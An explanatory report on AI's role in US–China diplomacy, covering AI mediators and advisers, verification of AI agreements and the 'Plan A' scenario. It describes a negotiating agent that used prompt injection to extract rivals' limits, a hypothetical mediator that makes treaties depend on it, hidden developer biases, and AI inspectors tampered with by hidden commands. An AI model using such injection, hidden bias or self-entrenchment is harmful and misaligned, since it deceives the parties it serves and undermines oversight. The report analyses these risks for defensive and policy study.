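The AI's answers about past agreements largely matched existing scholarship, but its draft agreements were less useful. Even the "minimalist" draft had Russia withdrawing its forces, an enormous concession. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. When the researchers asked for terms closer to Ukraine's interests, the AI dropped the pact, but its new draft kept Ukraine "nonaligned" while leaving it free to join NATO. The researchers concluded that without precise instructions, the AI might default to compromises that suited neither Ukraine nor the United States.

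CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* tested how well AI could predict leaders' reactions, which is part of an adviser's job. GPT-4o-mini played national leaders and answered each survey question 1,000 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of human experts. In both sets of answers, Ukraine would stay out of NATO for now and refuse to legally recognize Russia's conquests. But the model predicted that Moscow would be far less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament than most of the experts expected. Its answers also treated Western commercial access to Ukraine's resources as close to a red line, although Washington was pursuing a minerals deal.

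Asking a model the same question 1,000 times shows what it tends to answer, but does not correct errors in its assessment of Vladimir Putin. The leaders' true minimum terms are secret, so nobody can tell whether the model or the experts came closer. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this work dealt with an actual conflict between hostile states, but neither government was negotiating through the AI.

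In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds draw on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. They think AI's most credible role is helping human mediators with tasks such as translation and sorting information, and they recommend starting with a small pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios. Participants' main concerns included confidentiality and trust.

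### A mediator with a maker

Conciliation Resources' *AI and future mediation* suggests that a chatbot could be more objective than human mediators because it lacks their emotional baggage, but it can still favour one side. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), an AI strategist at Johns Hopkins University blamed differences between models on their makers: "The people who write the software — their biases come with it." The leading models are nearly all American or Chinese, so Washington and Beijing would each have reason to suspect a mediator built by the other side's companies.

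Governments have accepted partial mediators before. The United States brokered the 1978 Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel although it was Israel's closest ally. Egypt knew about that bias and could allow for it. If an AI mediator had a hidden tendency to give one side 51 per cent of every split, the bias would be much harder to notice.

The two governments could test an AI mediator for bias toward either side by giving it the same dispute twice, with their names swapped the second time. If the terms were not swapped too, the mediator would be treating them differently. The test would miss a bias that the mediator's developer had designed to appear only in real talks. A safer arrangement would let either side's mediator propose terms but have both governments' own advisers check them.

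### Terms that one side cannot judge

The right to reject a bad proposal protects a government only if it can recognise one. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, imagine an AI assistant, Medi, helping Alice and Bob agree on how to control a powerful system. Medi could secure agreement by suggesting a plan that is excellent for Alice and terrible for Bob in ways Bob cannot see. If Medi offered only fair plans, Bob might find them unappealing and reject them. Critch and Russell compare such a deal to a bet, which both people take because each expects to win.

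In the fishing dispute, a mediator might propose that A get 70 per cent of the catch in warm years and B get 70 per cent in cold years. A expects four years in five to be warm, while B expects four in five to be cold. Each therefore expects to average 62,000 tonnes, so both sign, although the total catch is only 100,000 tonnes. If A's forecast is right, B will average 38,000 tonnes, which is less than it would have accepted. A mediator with a good climate model would have known this when it proposed the deal.

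Critch and Russell think this conflict between attractive and fair terms will disappear only if the two sides come to share the same beliefs. The mediator could show both sides its forecast, if they trusted it, or avoid clauses that depend on disputed predictions. B's own adviser might also catch the problem, unless the mediator were much more capable. A treaty on future AI would be especially prone to this problem, because the parties would be trading limits on technology whose value neither could predict well.

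In another fictional scenario, many governments use an AI mediator that learns to maximise its own use. It settles small disputes in ways that satisfy the staff involved, but makes the agreements so complicated that governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. In reality, companies do train software to keep users engaged. Governments could reduce the danger by judging a mediator on whether disputes return, and by refusing to sign any treaty that their own lawyers cannot explain.

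### Persuasion and leaks

An AI mediator might also talk a negotiator into bad terms. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Diplomats should be harder to persuade than volunteers in a short online debate, because they have instructions and must defend any concession at home. But talks can last for months, and an AI mediator could learn a great deal about the negotiators in that time. Governments could limit its influence by accepting only written proposals and having people who never talk to the mediator review them. An AI adviser could be harder to guard against, since its own side trusts it and may stop questioning its work, as the users in the Wharton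 study did.

The danger of leaks has better experimental support. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, the agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to an AI system. It got rival agents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed for terms close to their limits. The rivals' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 per cent, but a state that expected to negotiate only once on a vital issue might not mind leaving a bad impression.

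An adviser that reads the other side's drafts could be tricked in the same way. If B learned that A would accept 40,000 tonnes, it could offer slightly more and keep nearly all of the 15,000 tonnes that the two sides should have shared. A mediator that stored both sides' minimums would be an even better target for spies. Even a mediator that only answered yes or no could leak the minimums if it allowed repeated questions, because B could raise its claim a little each time until the answer changed.

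The simplest protection is to keep a state's minimum out of any model that reads the other side's messages, and have ordinary software block offers below it. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) applied such outside checks to nine language models bargaining in a simulated freight market, but it also put each model's exact limits in its instructions, which a government should avoid. Two states could compare their minimums using cryptography and allow only one question, so that neither would have to trust an AI with the number it most wanted to hide.

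## How each side could check the other's compliance

A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check than a promise about how officers use their weapons, such as the Shenzhen promise that humans will stay involved in major military decisions. Very large training runs require chips, buildings and power lines that outsiders can find and count, while officers' decisions give them much less to observe.

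### What an inspector could see of the Shenzhen promise

Suppose China and the United States let each other's inspectors visit bases that keep attack drones. The inspectors could look at four things.

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The drone | Its sensors, computer and radio link | Which program it will run in combat |
| Rules and test reports | What operators are supposed to do | What they do under fire |
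| A demonstration | An operator approving a strike that day | What the drone does if the operator can't answer |
| Logs of past strikes | Who pressed which key, and when | Whether anyone edited the logs |

Armed forces keep records on human control of weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists what the Pentagon's directive requires before a unit receives an autonomous weapon. Lawyers must review it, engineers must test its hardware and software in realistic trials, and the military must write procedures and train operators. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or stop or ask a human. These records would show Chinese inspectors that the United States had complied on paper, but they would also reveal when the weapon fails, which the PLA would want to know before a war.

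Software makes the inspectors' job harder still. Suppose a setting in the drone's program makes it wait for approval before attacking. The inspectors could read the code and watch an operator approve a practice strike, but the next morning a technician could change the setting and send the new version to 200 drones in ten minutes. The drones would look the same, even from a metre away. Even a government that hadn't planned to cheat might keep the promise for years and then drop it in the first hour of a war, when jamming cuts off the operators and no inspector is there.

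*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggests that compliance may be harder to check in military systems than in civilian ones because the parties are adversaries. Governments could make the Shenzhen promise somewhat easier to check by tying it to hardware, for example by requiring each missile launcher to have a lock that a person must turn by hand. A government could cheat by removing the locks, but removing 1,000 of them would take much longer than changing a line of code.

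### Why large training runs are easier to check

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a rule requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. He thinks this is a reasonable place to start because a large run is a fairly visible industrial event and produces evidence before the model is finished.

Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary civilian AI.

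The size of a training run only roughly indicates what the model can do. Better algorithms can get more from the same computing power, and Daley notes that a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training. A limit on training also wouldn't help with the Shenzhen promise, because software that guides a drone can be small.

### The cost of letting inspectors in

The drone's test reports illustrate what *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) describes as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides may keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

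In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit, and each visit gave them a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific findings. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

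*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, identifies two features of a technology that affect this trade-off. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when the two look alike. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise from a distance, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes unrelated secrets.

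Most military AI is hard to inspect because it can have both routine and combat uses. The same model might sort maintenance reports and possible targets, so an inspector would need deep access to a command system to be sure how it was being used. A large training cluster is easier to recognise, but it may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector who measured how busy its chips were could also learn how fast the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military systems.

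### Counting chips

In the simplest method, each side declares its advanced chips and their locations in a register, which inspectors check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, on the grounds that secret data centres would be difficult to find.

Suppose a country declares 2 million chips but has secretly moved 20,000 of them. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If they check 300, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. However, this method can't detect chips the country never declared, which it may have smuggled in, made in a secret factory, or stockpiled before the agreement.

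To find unregistered chips, inspectors would need other sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports, social media and whistleblowers, followed by visits to suspicious sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims, based on a single analysis, that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling, such a site might draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes, but many factories draw that much too. The paper cautions that nobody has established how small a site outsiders could detect, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

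A government that cheated could also divide its chips among many small sites, since developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. This would make satellite images less useful, but whistleblowers could still report the scheme, and records tracking each chip from the factory could show that some were missing.

Counting chips is closer to ready than the other methods because it relies mostly on familiar techniques. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates that inspecting data centres would cost at most about as much as the inspections states already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Persuading companies and legislatures to admit foreign inspectors may be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that their objections could stop a scheme before any technical limit does.

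### Watching declared data centres

A chip register shows where the chips are but not how they are being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously measure power, heat and network traffic at declared sites. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does, so slower connections would hinder training but still let the data centre serve customers.

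The obvious way to cheat is to run a secret computing job alongside a declared one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used Nvidia A100 chips to measure how much hidden computing could escape a power meter. In the worst case, the readings ruled out almost nothing, because they were consistent with hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. A deceptive schedule that matched the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. With the strictest extra checks, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work, the limit fell to about 6 per cent. In a centre with 100,000 chips, that would still allow nearly 6,000 chips' worth of secret work.

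A verifier who repeats the work needs the developer's code and data, which brings back the problem of secrecy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, so inspectors could later tell if the owner had substituted other files. The method would not require both governments to trust the same processor. However, it would supply only raw evidence and would not help find undeclared clusters.

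The meters and cameras already exist, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites. Researchers have not yet shown that inspectors could use this equipment to reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work when the operator is a government trying to deceive them.

### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware packaged with a chip could also check compliance. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done, or prevent it from doing forbidden work. With the right cryptography, it might prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything about the model. This method could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off more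 than the other two.

Both governments would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and Beijing would suspect an American security chip for the same reason. The two sides could design one together and justify every design choice to each other. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs would still need a protective case that both sides trusted, which might mean putting one side's case inside the other's.

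Someone would also have to watch the factories. If testers took apart one finished device in 1,000 and a saboteur had slipped in 1,000 doctored ones, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 doctored devices, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Testing at this rate might be enough to enforce a limit on huge training runs, because breaking the limit would take many doctored chips. It would not protect a finished model, which a thief might be able to extract through a single compromised device.

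This method is the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the techniques best suited to checking a treaty mostly need more research or are still speculative, while the techniques available now have limited value for treaties. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong and the chips already in American data centres lack the processors this method needs, so both sides would have to keep counting older chips for years.

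### How long nuclear inspection took

Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures. They faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected all of them. But each replaced a weaker system, and some of those had failed badly. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA had existed for more than a decade before states agreed on its model for inspections in the early 1970s. That model concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it only after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. A chip register would likewise miss chips that countries did not declare.

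*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes copying the "challenge inspections" of the chemical weapons treaty, which let one state demand a surprise visit to a suspicious site in another. No state used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

Baker argues that if governments prepare, checking large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need secure ways to examine chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system they could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar path when they accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

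The comparison with nuclear test bans is weakest on timing. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing verification methods for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. He wants American and Chinese experts to begin joint or parallel trials before their governments settle on negotiating positions, and to repeat the trials in short cycles.

### A pause that gets harder to check

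An inspection system that works at first may become inadequate even while both sides comply. The economist Li Gan makes this argument in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) about agreements to pause frontier AI, such as the five-year pause proposed in Plan A. The paper models a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research, and their computing power doubles every six months.

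If the follower began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If it waited two years to start cheating, it would have far more chips and need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would then have less than half as long to detect the cheating, even though the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

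Gan then asks what inspection would be worth to each side. In his example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than complying. The less time inspectors have to catch a cheat, the faster they must work to keep that chance at 32 per cent, and the more inspection costs.

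| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to find it | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Neither country will accept an agreement that is worth less to it than racing. In the example of a three-year pause, the agreement's value falls to 1.0 after 18.9 months, and from then on it no longer justifies the inspection costs. Halving those costs would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, near the end of the pause, and doubling them would prevent it from starting. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would stop being worthwhile by month 10.9.

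Gan stresses that he chose these values and costs for illustration, so the exact date means little. The model may also be too optimistic about the United States and China. In the main example, the follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, and China almost certainly has more than that. In another of Gan's cases, the follower does research as if it had about 18 per cent of the leader's computing power and learns less from the leader, and the agreement lasts only 2.5 months. The inspection costs also leave out the damage from exposing secrets, and inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm.

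Other assumptions make cheating look too attractive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself. Katzke and Futerman also reject the assumption that a country would want to cheat on a complying partner. They think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each side would cheat only if it expected the other to, so inspection could work even if it were far from perfect.

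Gan's claim that the window is shrinking holds up better than the rest of the argument, because the window shrinks whenever chips keep accumulating while models do not improve. An agreement could slow this by also limiting how many chips each side adds, but that would be expensive because the same chips serve paying customers.

### AI as the inspector

An AI inspector could compare satellite pictures with a list of declared sites and detect when a site with 20,000 registered chips uses enough electricity for 30,000. It could search millions of shipping records for companies that exist only on paper. It could also check a drone's code for any sequence of steps that ends in an attack without approval.

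The evidence has to be genuine, however. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) discusses language models that judge whether an AI system follows the law. These models can miss things because they examine only written evidence, such as technical documents or logs, and there is still no general way to prove remotely that those documents describe the real models and data. For the Shenzhen promise, an AI inspector might show that a program always waits for approval, but not that the drones will run that program in a war.

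AI can also help a country cheat, for example by writing false logs that match a site's power readings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that hold up against highly capable AI. Published research on verification could also help evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

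Daley mainly worries that a better inspector could also spy more effectively. Reports on chip use that seem harmless might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and the inspected state must consider what future AI could extract from stored data. It may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt, so the other side demands more access. Improving the inspector could therefore make agreement harder. Daley proposes "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept.

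The two sides could put an AI inspector on a sealed computer inside the data centre being checked. It could read everything there but send out only "compliant", "not compliant" or "cannot tell", and the two sides would then destroy its memory. The host would need to be sure that no other information could get out. The other government would need to know that nobody had replaced the model, hidden commands in the records, or trained it to ignore certain chips. Daley cites early research that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but that research did not test a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

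The two governments could test an AI inspector by planting known violations in practice data. This would expose an error-prone model, but not a bias that its maker had designed to stay hidden in tests. Washington would therefore trust an American inspector most, but Beijing would suspect that one most of spying. Building the inspector together would help, but both sides would have to understand the model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, and researchers cannot yet do that reliably.

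A verdict without evidence would also be hard to act on. If the machine reported "not compliant" and Beijing denied it, Washington could not see the evidence without learning the secrets the sealed computer was meant to protect. Inspectors would have to visit the site. Either government could use every alarm as a pretext to look around its rival's laboratories, so the two sides would probably set a yearly limit on visits, and could end up arguing over what it should be.

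## Plan A and other blueprints for a US-China agreement on AI

Inspectors are useful only if the two governments have agreed what each may do and what happens if one cheats. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, is probably the most detailed attempt to write such an agreement. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

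Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. Its authors don't expect governments to adopt it, but they intend the later events as predictions of what would follow if governments did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while every other government pursues its own interests. The story therefore can't show that Washington would accept the plan. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent.

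### From a halt to shared research

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. They stop training new models but keep existing ones available to customers. Semafor's *View* says the pause lasts a couple of years, but the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* says the complete halt lasts about six months.

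By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium, although each still regulates its own companies. ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, describes the later stages. From 2030 to 2035, companies train steadily better models, up to the level of top human experts. The cap stays at that level until 2039 while researchers work out how to make superintelligence safe, and the limits loosen from 2040. Gan's model, in which a pause becomes harder to check as chips accumulate, applies to these years. Under Plan A, most progress would come from adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop people from remembering an algorithm.

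The consortium would work under what the project calls Total Research Transparency. Some data centres would only run finished models, and companies would train new ones at other sites that log all activity. The trained models and some of the training data would stay secret, but almost everything else, including code and experiments, would be open to anyone who asked. If a Chinese company tried a new training method, a professor in Ohio could buy time on the same machines, repeat the experiment and publish a warning.

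To prevent model theft, the training sites would be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data per second. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take under 12 days. Alexander's estimate that it would take decades would be right for a 1,000-terabyte model. The sites would also publish a copy of everything they sent, which is better protection because a thief would have to disguise the model as something else.

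The project hopes that openness will also weaken the race between companies. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people check it. A company might get better results from reasoning that humans can't read, so it has a reason to try this before a competitor does. If competitors could copy the method immediately, the company would gain little by giving up readable reasoning, which is safer. Outsiders could also look for hidden loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model.

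Openness would help secret projects too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a very rough guess that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak to them, compared with 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed sites they could not leave. The plan accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a bigger danger than secret projects. It also concedes that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them.

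Monitoring would also reach far beyond research. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments would gain physical access to most of what people ask AI systems to do. Use with guaranteed privacy would be limited to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while use without that guarantee could grow to the equivalent of 100 billion.

### What the figures rest on

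Alexander reports the project's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts about 99 per cent of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures are estimates, since nobody has attempted such a count. If China had 2 million advanced chips, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be 30,000 chips.

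The project calculates that a secret programme using the missing chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate also depends on guesses about how many algorithms leak and how much a few chips can do with them. If better algorithms made 30,000 chips as useful as 300,000 had been, a limit that looked safe in 2029 might not be safe in 2033.

Estimates of the preparation time differ partly because they cover different tasks. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the work but also has some stake in it. Friedman says the scenario moves from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core work, including physical inspection, has not started or is behind schedule. By comparison,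 scientists spent two decades preparing to verify the nuclear test ban.

The plan needs less technology at the start, because inspectors could check a complete halt by visiting declared sites, without looking at the code running there. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this first deal as a "crude stopgap". Checking compliance becomes harder when training resumes. The equipment should be affordable. The estimates in the interview are under $10 billion initially and perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

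The dates are assumptions as well. According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, but the authors estimate that AI smarter than humans is one to ten years away. If it came in 2028, a deal in 2029 would be too late. If it took until the late 2030s, governments would have more time to test inspections, but less reason to accept anything so intrusive now.

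### Data centres as hostages

Under Plan A, the response to a serious breach would be "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, next to China. The chips would need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If the United States broke the deal, China could stop sending the messages or destroy the sites in Mongolia. If American troops moved to seize the Chinese sites in Canada, China would destroy its own chips to prevent their capture.

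The locations would avoid Mazarr's objection to MAIM's threats of sabotage, because each country could destroy the other's newest data centres without attacking its homeland. A government tempted to cheat would expect to lose the chips it needed.

This works only if the other side notices the breach quickly, can destroy the chips quickly, and is willing to do so. Tom Davidson doubts all three in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. His main worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement speeds up the next. The project estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would therefore take about two weeks with those of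 2033.

Suppose that in 2033 a new American president becomes convinced that China is about to cheat and decides to go first:

1. On the first day, engineers in Mongolia feed false readings to the Chinese monitors. They start a forbidden project using algorithms that the consortium has banned but that anyone can look up.
2. On the third day, a Chinese auditor notices that the cooling system is working harder than it should. Washington blames a faulty sensor.
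3. On the fifth day, China's experts still disagree about what the readings mean. China's leader knows that if he attacks the sites in Mongolia, he will lose his own in Canada. He asks for two more days.
4. On the seventh day, the Americans copy their improved model to computers at home. China then stops the coded messages, but the Americans have disabled that mechanism, so it fires missiles. Within hours the sites in both Canada and Mongolia are gone.

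The United States now has a model that represents about six months of progress at the 2030 pace, and China does not. The Americans would have gained much less if the auditor had been believed on the third day and the coded messages had still worked, because the side that cheats gains more with each day of doubt.

China's leader might hesitate to destroy the American sites. Suppose that China would lose 40 per cent of everything it values if it lost the data centres, and all of it if America dominated. If destroying the American sites were certain to end the danger, he should do it once he thought domination was more than 40 per cent likely. But if the copied model would still leave the Americans with half their original chance of success, the threshold rises to about 57 per cent. His experts are divided, so he may not be that sure.

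Destruction would also weaken China's position in the race that followed. In 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent. Each would also have older chips in storage at home, beyond the other's reach, and the American stockpile would be ten times the size of China's. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which Forethought describes as most of the physical economy by then. Companies and voters would press hard for any other response.

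Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from the data centres it has abroad, so that it couldn't defend them while it finished cheating. He also considers letting AI systems destroy the sites without human approval, which would remove human hesitation but make a false alarm far more dangerous.

False alarms are more likely than with nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch but nothing comparable would detect forbidden research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the situation to learning of a nuclear launch from a panel of experts who often disagree. It adds that a government might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both sides' chips during a dispute over Taiwan.

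The two sides also need to settle disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that a model might learn new skills on the job. Chinese regulators think this is safe, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critique objects that the plan's only procedure for such cases is bargaining under threat. One of Plan A's authors replied that muddling through would still be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for something better. This reasonably answers the charge that the plan is incomplete, but a government would want to know how disputes would end before it let a rival switch off much of its economy.

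### A halt, or a shared laboratory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would stop large-scale training and dangerous AI research until the world could develop superintelligence safely. Existing AI services could continue. A member could respond to a serious breach with sanctions at first and, as a last resort, with sabotage or an attack on the site.

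The draft's advocates admit that it would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They still think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. American companies could no longer use their advantages in money and chips to build ever better models. But Washington would not have to publish its research or put data centres within Chinese reach, so it would give away less than under Plan A.

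Alexander's main objection to a long halt is that arms-control agreements eventually fall apart, as New START did. If governments spent the time doing nothing, they would return to the same race years later. Chips would also have improved, so a secret programme would need fewer of them. Under Plan A, AI systems about as capable as top human experts would use the time to work on safety. A halt would avoid the risk of relying on those systems before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy. The choice between the two therefore depends mostly on how long a deal would last and how much a more capable AI would help with safety research.

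Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has published a proposal for a third design, a laboratory that the two countries would run together. The laboratory alone would do little to slow the race, because each country could keep a better-funded national programme. To slow it, the two governments would also have to ban large training runs everywhere else, and enforcing that ban would require much the same inspectors as the halt.

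Inside the laboratory, American and Chinese researchers would see the same code, and neither country would have the lead. One government might begin a breach by calling its researchers home and restarting its own programme. The other could lock the building and keep the model, but the researchers who left would still know what they had learned. The AI Futures Project expects 47 per cent of algorithmic progress to leak from a guarded site whose staff can come and go. The two governments would also have to decide who controlled a finished model that might be more powerful than either of them. Plan A is meant to avoid that concentration of power by letting dozens of companies in many countries catch up.

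| | Plan A | Halt | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The speed of progress, and where chips are | Large training runs and dangerous research | Little, unless both sides also ban rival projects |
| Who keeps the lead | The American lead shrinks as others catch up | The United States gives up its technological lead | Neither, inside the laboratory |
| Answer to a breach | Cutting off or destroying the rival's new chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Closing the laboratory and returning to national programmes |
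| What Washington gives up | Secret research and safe sites for new data centres | The gains from better models | Sole control of the best model |
| What Beijing gives up | The same, and some control over domestic AI | The chance to overtake the United States in AI | Sole control of its best researchers' work |

### Would Washington give up its lead?

Friedman argues that Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain both sides would accept. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Under the plan, Chinese companies would get American algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive to Beijing but unacceptable to Washington. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but it doesn't persuade a country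 that dislikes the terms to sign.

Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning a race to superintelligence at 70 per cent, and the winner gets everything unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both countries lose everything. If the chance of losing control is 25 per cent, racing is worth 52.5 out of 100 to the United States and 22.5 to China. A deal that cut that risk to 5 per cent would leave 95 to share, so both should prefer many possible divisions to racing. But an equal division would give the United States only 47.5, less than it expects from racing. Washington would accept an equal division only if it thought the chance of losing control in a race was above about 32 per cent.

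Plan A puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30 per cent, according to ITmedia. If American leaders shared that estimate and cared only about extinction, they would reject an equal deal in this example. They might accept one if they also feared a war with China, or a few company heads gaining control of the government.

Replying to the critique, one of Plan A's authors said that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, Beijing would need the agreement less, but Washington would need it more. The best time for a deal may therefore be when each side thinks it could lose. As Chris McGuire argued, China is now close enough to think it can catch up. The critique adds that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, so its leaders may not believe that being a few months behind in AI would ruin them.

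A US president who wanted the deal would still face obstacles at home. The project itself expects leading AI companies and large parts of the executive branch to dislike publishing their research. Friedman points out that private companies own most of the data centres, courts would hear their claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He thinks the story wrongly assumes that the US government can command industry as China's does, and that China would be as open to outside auditors as America is. Chinese leaders might also prefer weaker AI that they fully controlled to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

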